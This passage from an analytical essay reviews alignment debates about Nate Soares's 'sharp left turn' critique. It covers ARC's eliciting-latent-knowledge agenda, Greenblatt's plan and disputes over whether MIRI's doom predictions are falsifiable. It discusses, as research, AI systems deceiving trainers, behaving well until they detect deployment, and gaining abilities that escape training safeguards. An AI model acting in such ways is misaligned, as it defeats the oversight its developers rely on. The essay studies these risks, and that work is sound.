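Christiano replied that Wentworth had taken "concrete" to mean "formalised". Christiano meant that someone who describes a difficulty should be able to discuss several examples of it, explain why those examples make particular approaches fail, and point out where the difficulty would appear in a plan. They should also be willing to revise their picture if it turned out not to appear there. The human-imitating reporter meets this standard. Christiano and his colleagues could describe, without a theorem, how it would answer questions about the vault and why training wouldn't remove it.

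The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* is an even simpler example of working this way. ARC wants to identify a structure such as a strawberry inside a model of physics. It starts with the game of life, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules, and tries to identify gliders, small patterns that move across the grid. ARC expects the same ideas to apply to quantum field theory and to messier AI systems. People can check each step of the example, but it can't show that the ideas will still work on an AI that has been through a sharp left turn.

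Christiano said he would probably agree with Wentworth about recurring bottlenecks if researchers had studied many plausible approaches, found that they failed, and used the sharp left turn to explain what the failures had in common. But he knew of no such pattern. He thought existing strategies had more basic problems: AIs might deceive their trainers, their concepts might not match human ones, or they might exploit the human judges of a debate. In his view, nobody had a strategy that overcame every difficulty people could describe and failed only because of a sharp left turn.

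This is weaker evidence against the sharp left turn than it may seem, because if every strategy fails early, nobody can observe which ones would have failed later. Christiano also acknowledged that Soares hadn't claimed to derive the idea from failed strategies. He thought Soares had some pretty good arguments and intuitions, but that their vagueness hid fatal holes. The missing pattern does weaken the case for using the sharp left turn to choose between agendas, because researchers can't say what a strategy that avoided it would do differently.

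Christiano tried to work out what Wentworth thought ARC was missing. If the known difficulties were symptoms of a deeper one, he saw no conflict with ARC's approach, because studying particular cases is a good way to learn about a deep problem. Physicists who are confused about something fundamental likewise study the simplest phenomenon that confuses them. If the known difficulties were distractions from a bigger one later in the plan, he thought ARC's approach already addressed this by trying to look at the whole plan and pick the step most likely to fail. He conceded that ARC's method would be in trouble if there were a good argument that plans will fail but no way to describe a failure. He had not seen such an argument but said he very much wanted to.

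Christiano illustrated his view with a cryptographer who notices that a secure communication system is open to a man-in-the-middle attack, in which an intruder intercepts messages and poses as each party to the other. The cryptographer works on better ways to distribute keys. A sceptic objects that the real difficulty is that security is hard, and that anyone with a true security mindset would worry about unknown dangers instead. Christiano said the sceptic's objection did not fairly summarise Wentworth's view. But he thought that people who are good at security spend most of their time on concrete risks, and that anyone who sees a real pattern behind those risks should be able to show it in a particular case.

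He had already tried to answer the worry about unknown dangers in a footnote to his first comment. Researchers can suppose that humans had never discovered some known fact about reasoning, and test whether an alignment strategy would still work on an AI that knew it. They can do the same with invented facts about mathematics or the causal structure of the world. This lets them describe cases in which nobody understands why an AI's thinking works.

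Wentworth called Christiano's answer a good reply and said he "basically" bought it. His agreement counts for more than a bystander's because he had given the fullest defence of working from intuitions about the hard part.

A third commenter added an engineer building a quantum computer to the story of the cryptographer. A large enough quantum computer would break many common methods of exchanging keys, however well the cryptographer had dealt with interception. The commenter argued that a concrete model can contain hidden assumptions, and that the whole system may fail if one of them is false. This is a good reason not to work only from a list of known attacks. But the quantum attack is also concrete in Christiano's sense. Peter Shor published the algorithm behind it in 1994, before any machine could run it.

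### Who was vague about what

Ngo suggested that each side found the other vague about a different thing. Christiano complains that Soares and Yudkowsky don't give concrete problems, and they complain that he and other researchers don't give concrete solutions.

In Yudkowsky's version of the complaint, people often don't specify what task they want an AI to perform. They imagine a powerful AI when someone objects that their safe one would be useless, and a weak AI when someone objects that it would be dangerous. They therefore never have to produce a proposal that is both safe and useful.

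Christiano thought Ngo had noticed something real but misdescribed this dispute. ARC was trying to be concrete about both solutions and problems by writing algorithms meant to solve ELK and then looking for examples in which they did the wrong thing. Christiano also spent a significant amount of time looking for the best arguments that ARC's plans would fail. He said that Soares and Yudkowsky were vague about everything. He thought they would say that he was concrete about the parts that didn't matter and kept pushing the difficulty into the parts he left vague. He believed the real disagreement was about what kind of concreteness is possible or desirable in alignment research, and Ngo agreed that this was a better description. Christiano did accept Ngo's suggestion that how well anyone understands the problem was a big crux.

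Ngo had also warned that someone following Wentworth's advice could spend unlimited time trying to define a part of the problem that doesn't exist. Wentworth replied that if that part didn't exist, researchers might never notice a pattern, and if they imagined one, they would probably discover their mistake when they tried to formalise it. He called his method strictly better than Christiano's because it used all the same evidence and more.

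But extra evidence helps only if researchers can judge how reliable it is, and several plans could easily seem to fail for similar reasons because the same mistake was made in assessing each one. Christiano didn't ignore intuitions either, and was happy for them to guide the choice of examples. Ngo saw little difference between Wentworth's attempts to formalise a problem and Christiano's attempts to make it concrete, because either can lead to the other. But he thought people get lost in abstractions so easily that they should use many more examples, and that examples help to convey an idea even when its author isn't lost.

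Rohin Shah's comment on Soares's survey shows how much a missing detail can matter. Shah found it hard to understand why Soares and Yudkowsky thought a sharp left turn so likely, so he tried to state their assumptions himself. One was that there is roughly one natural structure for highly capable thinking. Shah agreed that the plans he had in mind wouldn't help much if that is true. But he didn't agree if there are many possible structures and the dangerous one is only the default, because stronger oversight might lead training to a different one. His assessment of his own plans therefore depended on which version Soares believed.

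### Soares's notes on Greenblatt's plan

In September 2022, Soares published notes on Greenblatt's agenda that were far more detailed than the ELK section of his survey. They came from conversations in April, before the survey, so he hadn't written them to answer Christiano's July comment.

According to the notes, Greenblatt's plan makes three assumptions. Developers will create AGI by something like gradient descent on a fixed architecture, they will be able to choose how to train the first AGIs without falling behind competitors, and gradient descent or something like it will drive most of the gains in ability. The plan then has two parts:

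1. Pretend that developers have a perfect measure of good behaviour and the services of the Devil, who can find the inputs on which the AI behaves worst by that measure. Gradient descent trains the bad behaviour away.
2. Replace both with ELK. Developers don't need a perfect measure or a perfect adversary if they can catch misbehaviour as soon as the AI itself begins to know about it.

The plan aims for an AI that works well in situations like those in its training and at least avoids catastrophe elsewhere.

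Soares gives seven responses, most of which express doubt. The most concrete is that an AI might behave well until it can tell it is no longer in training. Developers would struggle to fake the evidence that would convince an AI it had been deployed, so they might have to manipulate its internal states instead. This response meets Christiano's standard because it identifies where the plan would fail and why. But ARC already took this deception problem seriously, and it can arise without a sharp left turn.

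Soares adds much less about the sharp left turn itself. He repeats the comparison with human culture and says there is a solid chance that abilities will at some point generalise far beyond training while the plan's guarantees don't. He doesn't describe the mechanism Christiano had asked for, a process inside an AI that would cause this. Soares also reports that Greenblatt had some hope of extending the plan to abilities that don't come from gradient descent, but says he didn't understand any of the "vague gestures" towards those ideas. That extension could have answered Soares's main objection, so both sides were vague about the same part of the dispute. The notes did make it much clearer which plan Soares was rejecting.

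A commenter on the notes raised a more specific problem. If developers use ELK to train away every sign that an AI knows it is deceiving them, at best they get an AI that doesn't know it is deceptive but could still be deceiving them. A researcher at ARC replied that the organisation hoped to use ELK to choose actions that keep people safe and leave them time to work out what they want. The researcher expected two or three big difficulties with this, but thought the plan would more likely fail at an earlier step.

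The notes also include a conditional statement that Soares hoped everyone could accept, whether or not they believed its premises. It holds that plans like Christiano's offer little hope if at least one condition from each row is true:

| Group | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Correcting and deploying early AGIs | Gradient descent can't quickly and easily move their goals far enough towards the intended ones; or humanity's survival requires early deployments that are high-stakes and unlike training |
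| Getting past the safeguards | Adversarial training can't stop the AGIs from telling deployment from training; or the most critical outputs are easy to distinguish from the rest; or the AGIs can gain significant abilities by means other than gradient descent |

This is more exact than the survey, where Soares presented abilities from outside gradient descent as a serious objection in its own right. Here they are one of three conditions in the second group, and they count against the plan only if a condition from the first group also holds.

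According to Soares, Greenblatt tentatively accepted the statement and Christiano did not. A commenter who replied to that passage agreed only that this specific plan was much less likely to work under those conditions. The commenter thought work on various parts of the plan would still be a good bet, even if the conditions were quite certain to hold.

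## The charge that the critiques could not be shown wrong

Even if Soares had described the sharp left turn in all the detail Christiano wanted, his claim might still have been impossible to test. People who call a critique like this unfalsifiable may mean that no proposal could ever satisfy the critic, or that no observation before a catastrophe could count against his view. One charge can be true without the other, since a critic might tell researchers exactly what would satisfy him and still hold a theory that they can't test in time.

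### What would satisfy the critic

A short LessWrong post from May 2022 comes close to rejecting every possible proposal. Its author mocks ARC's work as "ELK shaving", a play on yak shaving, the endless small chores that must be finished before the real task can start. He or she argues that a hundred pages of competing actors and causal diagrams let people feel they are making progress while ignoring the core problem, which is that a sufficiently smart AI can do whatever it likes. The author was confused by other people's optimism about ELK and hoped to be wrong.

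If that premise is enough to reject ELK, it is also enough to reject interpretability, truthfulness and MIRI's own research, so it is no reason to prefer one agenda to another. The argument also rests on confusing what an AI can do with what it tries to do. An aligned superintelligence could also do whatever it liked, and alignment researchers are trying to influence what it would like. A better question in the post is why anyone who doesn't already trust an AI should trust its answer about whether it is lying. ARC raised much the same question when it described a reporter that says whatever a human would believe. A commenter pointed out that much of the paper covers naive strategies and why they fail.

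In his survey, Soares approved of the aims of natural abstractions and ambitious interpretability, so he doesn't reject everything. He doesn't demand certainty either. In a footnote to his earlier post, he called the search for provable safety guarantees silly and said he was happy to call an AGI "safe" if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He would not have set that threshold if he wanted the test to be impossible to pass.

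He also described ways researchers could change his verdicts. He suggested to his imaginary Ngo and Shah that both sides list ways of training an AI with the danger in mind. He would then go through their list and either explain why each item would fail or find one that surprised him and revise his view. He asked Armstrong for an example of present-day research on image classifiers that would help with the sharp left turn. He told his imaginary Hebbar that it was fine not to believe in the problem and that he would like to hear why, but that an objection to the problem's existence was not a solution to it.

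He argues that the ELK reporter must either fall behind the AI or need aligning itself. This dilemma is the closest he comes to an objection that nothing could answer, because a critic could say the same about any scheme in which one AI watches another. But researchers can dispute its premises, and Christiano disputed one by denying that the reporter is a separate AI. If Christiano is right, the dilemma fails for ELK, whereas no fact about ELK could answer the complaint that a smart AI can do whatever it likes.

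### The results Soares ruled out in advance

Soares raised the other charge himself. In another footnote to the same post, an imaginary reader asks whether his view is unfalsifiable, since he seems ready to keep believing that alignment is hard even as evidence arrives that it is easy. Soares replied that if a language model learns to answer moral questions as well as other questions, that is not much evidence either way. He said he was naming in advance some results that he wouldn't count against his view, not planning to ignore evidence. He did this partly so that he could refer back to the post when people later crowed about those results and asked him to update.

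Soares reasoned by comparison with chimps and squirrels. Chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but if someone made both animals far more intelligent, he saw no particular reason to think the chimps would be more likely to give up their hunger and eat only for the sake of their genes. Likewise, a model that answers a moral question correctly has shown that it knows what people consider right, which is different from being motivated by it. Soares expected AIs to improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, and he expected this to give people a false sense of security.

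According to Soares, some of his opponents had attributed a different forecast to him. They told him that if he was right, language models would turn out to be mysteriously worse at ethical questions than at other questions, and that they could update their views when that happened. He protested that his model did not predict this.

Bayes's rule makes it possible to say how much such a result should matter. An observation changes someone's confidence in a theory only if it is more likely, or less likely, under that theory than under the alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Soares is 90% confident in the sharp left turn. He thinks a language model would answer moral questions well with probability 0.90 if he is right and 0.95 if he is wrong. The model then answers them well. His new confidence is

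(0.9 × 0.90) / (0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.81 / 0.905, or about 89.5%.

An opponent might think that Soares's theory makes good answers much less likely, with a probability of 0.30. The same calculation then gives 0.27 / 0.365, or about 74%. The table also shows the result if the model had answered badly.

| Chance of good answers if Soares is right | Chance of good answers if he is wrong | His confidence after good answers | His confidence after bad answers |
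|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 74% | 99.2% |

Soares could therefore barely change his view while his opponent demands a large update, and neither would be making a mistake in probability, because they disagree about what his theory predicts. The text supports Soares here. His story about the company OpenMind includes an AI that answers moral questions correctly before its sharp left turn, so his theory would lead people to expect good answers.

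The last column is a check on his consistency. If he would have treated bad answers as strong support for his view, he has to treat good answers as evidence against it rather than dismiss them.

Small updates can also add up. Twenty independent results like the one in the middle row would reduce his confidence from 90% to about 75%. But twenty tests of how well similar models answer moral questions are far from independent, and if good answers are equally likely under both theories, they wouldn't change his confidence however many there were.

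Naming the results in advance protects Soares from the suspicion that he adjusted his theory to fit later events, but not events before June 2022. One critic of MIRI argued that its older illustrations, such as the sorcerer's apprentice whose enchanted broom follows an order far too literally, had suggested that it would be hard to make a machine that simply did what people wanted. The critic found helpful language models surprising and the remaining arguments for the difficulty of alignment esoteric. If the older theory made such models unlikely, it should have lost credibility when they appeared, even if the 2022 version predicts them.

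The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists normally protect the core of a research programme by revising the assumptions around it, and that this is reasonable as long as the revisions lead to new predictions, some of which come true. A programme degenerates when its defenders only adjust it to accommodate facts already known. By that standard, the distinction between knowing what people value and caring about it is a respectable addition to MIRI's case if it helps predict how AIs will behave, but a weak one if it only explains why their good behaviour so far doesn't count.

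### Why the case must rest on earlier arguments

Soares admitted that, inconveniently, his model implies that sceptics are liable to remain sceptical until it is too late, because people have already seen most of the evidence he expects to give advance warning.

If everything researchers are likely to observe before the turn is about equally probable whether Soares is right or wrong, then someone who starts out 90% sure he is right will stay near 90%, and someone who starts at 10% will stay near 10%. Those observations can't justify either starting point, so Soares has to justify his with what was already available in 2022, mostly human evolution and his argument about why abilities survive the turn when obedience does not.

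Shah drew a weaker conclusion from the same history. In the survey, the imaginary Ngo and Shah observe that natural selection never tried to make humans care about genetic fitness, so a little cleverness in training might be enough to avoid the same result. Shah said this described well why the evolution analogy didn't convince him that a sharp left turn is very likely. If Soares's theory is right, tests of present models would do little to settle this disagreement. Theoretical work still could, since Soares said that a technical understanding of intelligence might undermine his view.

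Soares's claim is falsifiable by the best-known definition. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, required that a theory rule out some possible observation. Soares's theory rules out a full superintelligence that arrives without a sharp left turn, and he agreed that this would convince him he was wrong. But it would come too late to affect anyone's choice of research. Popper never claimed that an untestable statement must be false, so someone who thinks the sharp left turn can't be tested in time still needs another reason to reject it.

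### Barnett's complaint

The charge returned in 2024 against MIRI as a whole. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, published on 29 May, MIRI said its objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It wasn't focusing on demonstrations of frightening capabilities, and it wrote that the capabilities that worried it most can't really be demonstrated until it is too late. This is close to the property that Soares had called inconvenient. MIRI did support other groups' attempts to demonstrate intermediate capabilities, so it didn't regard all advance evidence as useless.

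Matthew Barnett, who had spent years engaging with MIRI's arguments and forecasting AI, replied in a comment. He believed several people at MIRI put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% without a global pause, while he put it below 20%. He complained that MIRI relies on analogies and metaphors instead of models that people can check against observations, which made it hard for him to respond precisely. He also said that MIRI's researchers rarely make novel predictions about what will happen before doom, which makes their theories appear unfalsifiable. To his knowledge, they had made no major prediction in twenty years that observation had confirmed.

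Barnett mainly argued that anyone whose model supports such sweeping claims with high confidence should almost certainly be able to use it to make novel predictions about the world before doom, and that these predictions would help others judge whether the model is right. He also started from a low prior probability of doom, based on the record of past technologies, and thought that purely theoretical arguments should rarely overcome it. The charge continued after the discussion under MIRI's post, and a 2025 essay was titled "Unfalsifiable stories of doom".

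A former MIRI researcher didn't see why a model that predicts doom should also yield practical insights about AI. The researcher believed something close to one part of Barnett's summary, that someone will build a powerful agent with its own goals, but had little idea how or when the first company would do it.

Barnett's complaint is also in tension with another that commenters made in the same discussion. One of them said that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI, had mocked neural networks as a route to AI, and had downplayed the importance of computing power. If this is fair, Yudkowsky made testable claims and got them wrong. Both complaints can be true only if they concern different parts of MIRI's view. The claims about how people would build AI were testable, but the claim about what happens after a sharp left turn mostly isn't.

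### Endpoints and the road to them

Yudkowsky had an answer to this kind of criticism, which is that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points. Barnett called it a cop-out that reverses the usual pattern in forecasting. Several commenters defended it with examples:

- Climate scientists can make reasonable predictions for 2100, although nobody can predict the weather two months ahead.
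- Chemists can predict the stable state in which a reaction will end more easily than the unstable states it passes through.
- Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed after an hour.
- A person who can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, can be sure that it will beat a human.

An atom with a one-minute half-life has about a one in a billion billion chance of surviving for an hour, which is one half multiplied by itself sixty times. So Yudkowsky's principle is sometimes true, and Barnett accepted that. But physicists know the half-life because they have watched many such atoms decay, and the theory that predicts almost certain decay within an hour also predicts a 50% chance of decay within the first minute. People likewise know that Stockfish will win because it has played many games.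 In both cases, confidence about the endpoint comes from a theory that has already passed tests on a shorter scale.

Barnett made a similar point using chemistry, where there are strong empirical and theoretical reasons to expect a reaction to settle into equilibrium. He had seen no compelling argument that AGI leads to an equilibrium that hardly depends on how people develop it, and showing that every human is dead in that equilibrium would take further evidence. He thought the chess analogy left too many assumptions unstated, including that humanity and the AIs are two players in a contest only one can win, that the AI wants to win, and that winning means killing everyone, when it might mean only getting more resources.

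Another commenter proposed a fairer standard, under which it is reasonable to ask MIRI for predictions that follow from its particular theory but not for predictions about anything else. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can usually predict where it will appear in the sky before impact, but not what colour it will be. Similarly, people who predicted that covid would infect millions within five months also had predictions for the second month.

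Someone replied that people guessed humans would fly long before they had a working aircraft, because birds showed that flight was possible. They argued that intelligence likewise exists and is powerful, so it is reasonable to worry about machines that have more of it. Barnett accepted that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he objected to going from there to a probability above 80%. The bird argument doesn't justify that step because it shows only that something is possible.

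### Does near-certainty imply sharp predictions?

In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter took Barnett's argument about confidence further. The commenter understood MIRI to put the chance of doom above 99% because of a deep insight into intelligence. The commenter thought a causal model precise enough to support that figure should also give precise predictions about intelligence before doom, and called its failure to do so "an absolutely immense red flag". The commenter added that someone who prophesied a supernatural catastrophe would have to show people other miracles before they repented.

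As a point of logic, this is too strong. If the world could take any one of ten equally likely routes to the same catastrophe, someone could be 99% sure of the catastrophe and still give each route less than a 10% chance. A commenter under MIRI's post understood Soares to have a case of this kind, with several separate ways to reach a probability above 80%, but didn't know what they were. Until someone lists the routes, outsiders can't check whether each leads to catastrophe or whether they all depend on the same premise.

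The red flag is more serious if the confidence comes from a single mechanism. If abilities tend to generalise farther than alignment does, researchers might expect to see a mild form of this gap in weaker systems. Soares expects the gap only once abilities start to generalise extremely well. His reason for this threshold is that humans crossed it and chimps did not. But the threshold also removes most of the cases that could show the mechanism is wrong, so it needs better support than an ordinary detail of the theory.

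A defender of the pessimists replied with a cartoon of a dog sitting in a burning room. The people who warn that the fire will kill the dog also predicted that the room would get hotter and brighter, and it is. This refutes anyone who said the fire would go out, but not someone who agreed that the room would get hotter and thought the dog would survive. The defender said that pessimists had likewise made testable predictions against people who thought AGI was impossible in their lifetimes, or who expected it to be a passive tool or a collection of separate modules. But these predictions could not distinguish the pessimists' view from that of optimists who also expected a single AGI that acts on its own.

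### A relation between two theories

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts, generalised this idea after discussing it with Barnett in person. He argued that falsifiability is a symmetric relation between two theories. Calling a theory unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that it makes the same predictions as its rival, which makes the rival equally unfalsifiable. A sceptic may still prefer the rival because it seemed more likely from the start, but can't use the lack of a test as an argument for it. In Kokotajlo's view, MIRI's theories and the optimistic ones make the same predictions until it is basically too late. He considered this unfortunate for humanity, but not a mark against MIRI's theories in particular.

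Another commenter, Martin Randall, preferred the standard definition, under which a theory is falsifiable if a test could logically contradict it. He argued that a theory can be falsifiable even when its negation is not. Jesus returning tomorrow would refute the theory that he will never return, but no number of days without his return would refute the theory that he will return someday. Popper had made the same point about statements that something exists somewhere or will happen at some time, which no finite search can refute.

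Kokotajlo answered that every day without a return is slight evidence against the theory that predicts one, so enough days would come close to falsifying it. He also thought the standard definition was too strict, because no observation could logically contradict mainstream cosmology, which allows a tiny probability that random fluctuations will produce an observer with any experiences at all. Randall replied that cosmologists simply assume they are not such observers, which makes their theories testable.

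The sharp left turn resembles Randall's example because Soares says it will happen "at some point". Kokotajlo's answer works only if the theory also gives some idea of when the predicted event will happen. Suppose that Soares, again 90% confident, divided the road to superintelligence into ten steps and thought that, if he is right, the turn is equally likely to come at any of them. After five steps without a turn, his confidence should fall to about 82%, and after nine to about 47%. If he divided the same road into a hundred steps, five steps without a turn would lower his confidence only to 89.5%. To count the years without a turn against him, people therefore need to know how much of the road AI development has covered, and he gave no scale for measuring that.

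Randall also explained why it matters that a theory risks being wrong. If one theory predicts that the sky is not green and another allows either possibility, a blue sky is compatible with both. But the first theory gave a blue sky a higher probability, so it should gain credibility at the second's expense. He gave MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, as an example of predictions without that risk. It implied that an AI can earn money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. He thought these predictions had held up very well, but no failure could have refuted them. If the AI model Claude had no charisma in 2025, it would still be true that an AI can be charismatic. Randall didn't claim that one blog post proved Barnett's complaint.

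Kokotajlo is right that a tie in predictions is no reason to prefer the optimists' theory, but Randall is right that theories don't always tie, and that the more permissive of two theories deserves less credit when the other turns out to be correct. Which point applies depends on the observation. Good answers to moral questions are about equally likely under both theories, so they don't favor either one. The review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, traces part of the conflict between Soares's claim and the opposite one to different assumptions about how much AIs will act on their own and how much people will supervise them. If that is correct, watching AIs that act with little supervision would be more likely to show which theory is right than testing closely supervised ones.

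### Judging the forecaster

Kokotajlo still found talk of falsifiability useful for judging people. Fortune-tellers and pundits avoid saying anything their listeners don't already expect, while good forecasters look for disagreements and bet on them. He rated MIRI above the average intellectual by this measure, but below some others in the AI risk community. He thought he and Barnett both had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky.

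Barnett's opinion of Kokotajlo supports this reading. When Kokotajlo asked whether the same complaints applied to him, Barnett said he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had repeatedly made detailed predictions about the next several years. Yet Kokotajlo described his views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme, and put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad above 50%. So Barnett wasn't calling views unfalsifiable simply because he disliked their conclusion. Kokotajlo did differ from MIRI on the premise that matters most here, the sharp left turn. He didn't expect it to be particularly sharp, and he didn't find the concept very useful.

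Kokotajlo also thought the charge was unfair because of how the argument had developed. In his account, MIRI used to say that AGI was coming and would kill everyone, and other people denied both claims. As evidence accumulated, they accepted the first claim and then objected that the second was unfalsifiable. This is a good reason to give MIRI credit for getting the first claim right. Another commenter doubted that the credit extends to the second, and compared MIRI to the physicists who correctly predicted the Higgs boson but wrongly expected supersymmetry, a theory meant to explain the particle's mass.

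A commenter called TurnTrout said that MIRI seemed to have become more confident over time. TurnTrout argued that if observations had made MIRI more confident, the opposite observations would have made it less confident, so its theory had been open to refutation all along. If the theory makes no predictions about the present, MIRI's supporters can't count anything that has happened so far as evidence for it. The last two columns of the table of moral answers are based on this rule. Someone replied that a mathematician can learn something new overnight without observing anything. TurnTrout agreed and said the argument was meant to cover only empirical evidence.

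Another participant instead attributed their growing pessimism to years of watching other people reason badly about alignment and fail to learn from the flaws in their own approaches. This experience led them to predict, for example, that there would still be no clear theory of alignment. Such predictions could turn out to be false, but they are about researchers, and an optimist who thinks nobody needs a clear theory would also make the one about a clear theory.

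### Ngo's admission

The optimists have a claim that is just as hard to test. In the survey, the imaginary Ngo and Shah suggest that something unexpected might make the problem easy. Soares replies that he has considered many clever ideas and can already see that they would fail. The real Ngo answered that unexpected ideas are, by definition, the ones Soares hasn't considered yet. Ngo expected this answer to frustrate Soares, because it seemed to make Ngo's own position unfalsifiable.

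Ngo's hope that some idea will work has the same form as the claim that a sharp left turn will come at some point. However many ideas Soares rejects, the next one might work, and Ngo can't say what it will be. But Ngo relied much less on his hope than Soares did on his claim. He gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20% and considered many other possibilities plausible. He also corrected the line in which an imaginary version of him doesn't see why Soares is worried. Ngo said he was worried for the same reasons but didn't see why Soares was so confident.

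Ngo used his untestable possibility only to argue for uncertainty, which is a fair use, though it would be a poor reason for near-certainty in either direction. He also thought his admission made little practical difference, because he wanted people to look harder for a new idea rather than relax and wait for one. He wanted them to do this by working on the assumption that the problem is hard, and he said posts like Soares's helped with that.

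## Whether the critics described the agendas fairly

Soares wrote most of the researchers' lines in his survey himself, including the one Ngo corrected, and he was open about how rough some of them were. He described the speaker based on Ngo and Shah as a fairly straw version of someone with their intuitions. He took Hubinger's plan from a recent conversation and Hebbar's from the last time they had talked in person, and warned that he might have summarised Hebbar poorly. In his footnote about Armstrong, he wrote that he hoped commenters would correct any mistakes.

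Soares therefore published first and left most of the checking to his readers. This matters more in a critique of a whole agenda than in ordinary criticism, where the critic can quote the disputed claim, such as a theorem. A critic of an agenda has to say what it is for, and researchers often haven't written that down in one place.

### Quotation, paraphrase and the ideological Turing test

Soares would have liked every section to pass an ideological Turing test. Zack M. Davis, who reviewed the post on LessWrong in January 2024, held that a critic needs to quote what the author published but doesn't need to pass the test. A critic who misunderstands a researcher can still reason carefully about sentences the researcher wrote. If he argues only against his own paraphrase, readers can't tell whether the researcher ever held the view.

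Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, answered that checking a survey of so many people with each of them takes too much effort, and that commenters can correct it afterwards. Ruby had said something similar when the site curated the post in 2022, and was glad that Soares had published his criticisms before they were fully defensible.

An exchange under the post shows how long it can take to clarify a single point. On 9 September 2022, Ben West asked what Soares meant by his comparison with an observer who scans evolving brains, since scientists do study animal brains to understand human ones. He later suggested that Soares might think studying nonhuman brains is useless for this purpose, or only that it is much less effective and would take longer than we have. Bensinger was still answering on 27 September, so even with a willing respondent, the discussion of one analogy had lasted eighteen days,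 and Soares had thirteen approaches to cover.

This supports Raemon against anyone who demands an ideological Turing test. It is a weaker answer to Davis, because a critic can quote a published paper without waiting for a reply.

Davis's rule would have helped most with Truthful AI. If Soares had quoted Evans and colleagues on the difference between truthfulness and alignment, he could hardly have presented their work as a failed attempt at alignment. He could still have asked whether it would help.

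The rule works less well for other sections. Armstrong's public writing had puzzled Soares, so quotations from it might have puzzled readers too. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi wrote in November 2021 that Hubinger had a full research agenda but hadn't made it public. If critics could judge only published text, they would have to ignore unpublished plans, even ones that already influence what people work on. A more workable rule would be to quote published text where it exists and consult the researcher where it doesn't, which would have left Soares with only a handful of people to write to.

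Commenters corrected Soares quickly. Christiano replied the same day and Cotton-Barratt the next. But Soares's post continued to list Truthful AI among the plans that assume the problem away or hope to avoid it. The post also appeared on more than one forum, each with its own comments, so someone who read it in one place could miss a correction made in another. If a researcher never replies, readers can't tell whether she agrees, is busy, or hasn't seen the post.

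Soares gave no passage that readers could check the imaginary Cotton-Barratt's plan against. Disputes about what someone said are much easier to settle when there is a text to search. For example, one reader, Devin Kalish, disliked how often Soares used the word "dignity". Another commenter objected that it appeared only once, and Bensinger agreed. Kalish then quoted two lines containing "undignified" and "dignified", and thirteen minutes later Bensinger conceded that he had forgotten to check for variants.

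### What the researchers said about their portraits

The table compares Soares's descriptions with what the researchers themselves said.

| Agenda | Soares's description | The researchers' response | Effect on his verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful AI | Make AGIs truthful, then ask them whether they are plotting anything and how to fix it | Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden: nobody offered it as a full plan for alignment | Still doesn't attack the hard problem, but may deserve a better class |
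| ELK | A reporter decodes the AI's thinking, so that training can correct bad behaviour early | Christiano: the reporter isn't a separate AI decoding an alien mind. Mark Xu: ELK targets a different part of the problem | Weakens one of his two objections, and may deserve a better class |
| Careful training | Train cleverly and hope the problem proves easy | Shah: accepts that his plans don't engage much with a sharp left turn. Ngo: shares the worry but not the confidence | None |
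| Concept extrapolation | In Armstrong's and Gorman's own words | They asked for their own words before publication | No error to correct |

The corrections therefore affect the verdict in two of the four cases, but they don't show that either agenda would solve the problem Soares cares about most. The four cases also aren't a random sample of the survey, since people who feel misdescribed have more reason to write in.

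Cotton-Barratt gave two reasons for working on Truthful AI. Given enough time to develop, institutions that hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness might help society handle hard problems, including alignment. The topic might also attract talented people who wouldn't otherwise think about alignment, and some of what they learned might carry over. He called the idea of using a fully truthful AI to help with alignment "more a hypothetical sideshow than a real plan". He expected his co-authors to agree, and one of them, Finnveden, made much the same point.

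He told Soares that it would be fair to berate him for choosing not to work on the hard part, but he rejected the charge of missing the point. The distinction matters because Soares's test is to ask what would follow if an agenda succeeded on its own terms. With Truthful AI, Soares tested a goal that the authors considered a sideshow instead of their main one. He never asked how much a society that still had to solve alignment would benefit from good institutions for truthful AI. The answer might be "not much", or it might be the same modest help he credited to interpretability and concept extrapolation.

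Xu similarly said that ARC didn't intend ELK to deal with a sharp left turn. ARC wanted it for judging the consequences of an AI's actions, a problem that would remain even if the AI's abilities grew smoothly. If so, Soares was right that ELK doesn't solve his central problem, but it doesn't follow that ELK assumes the problem away. ELK would belong with the work on other real problems, which Soares endorses.

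Christiano's correction matters more to the argument because it undercuts Soares's claim that a good reporter would itself need aligning, but not the objection about abilities from outside gradient descent. It is also unclear whose plan Soares got wrong. His speaker was Greenblatt, whose version of ELK he knew from conversations, while Christiano and Xu were replying on behalf of ARC. Some of what they called inaccurate may have been a fair account of Greenblatt's version. But Soares named the section after ARC's problem, so readers would probably take it as a description of ARC's work.

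Shah accepted much of how he was described. He said he set the sharp left turn aside mostly because he doesn't expect it, not because he thought it hopeless. The line that Ngo corrected could mislead a newcomer about how much the two sides agree, but Soares's complaint about the plan didn't depend on it.

Armstrong had the most control over how Soares described him, but Soares judged him no more favorably than he judged the imaginary Nanda. Because the description was accurate, readers can see that Armstrong and Soares disagree about what will help rather than about what Armstrong is doing.

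Shimi independently described Wentworth's agenda in a November 2021 list of promising work. He described it as checking whether neural networks learn abstractions similar to those humans use, and said alignment should be far easier if Wentworth is right. Soares put more weight on finding a common format for concepts, but he gave the same reason why success would matter. Shimi was in an angry argument with MIRI's supporters when he wrote the list, so he had no reason to favor their view of the field.

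### Fake work and fakers

That argument was also about whether the work was described fairly. In a discussion published in November 2021, Yudkowsky described much alignment work as "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". Shimi read him as claiming that all but about three people were faking it, and that even those three were entirely wrong.

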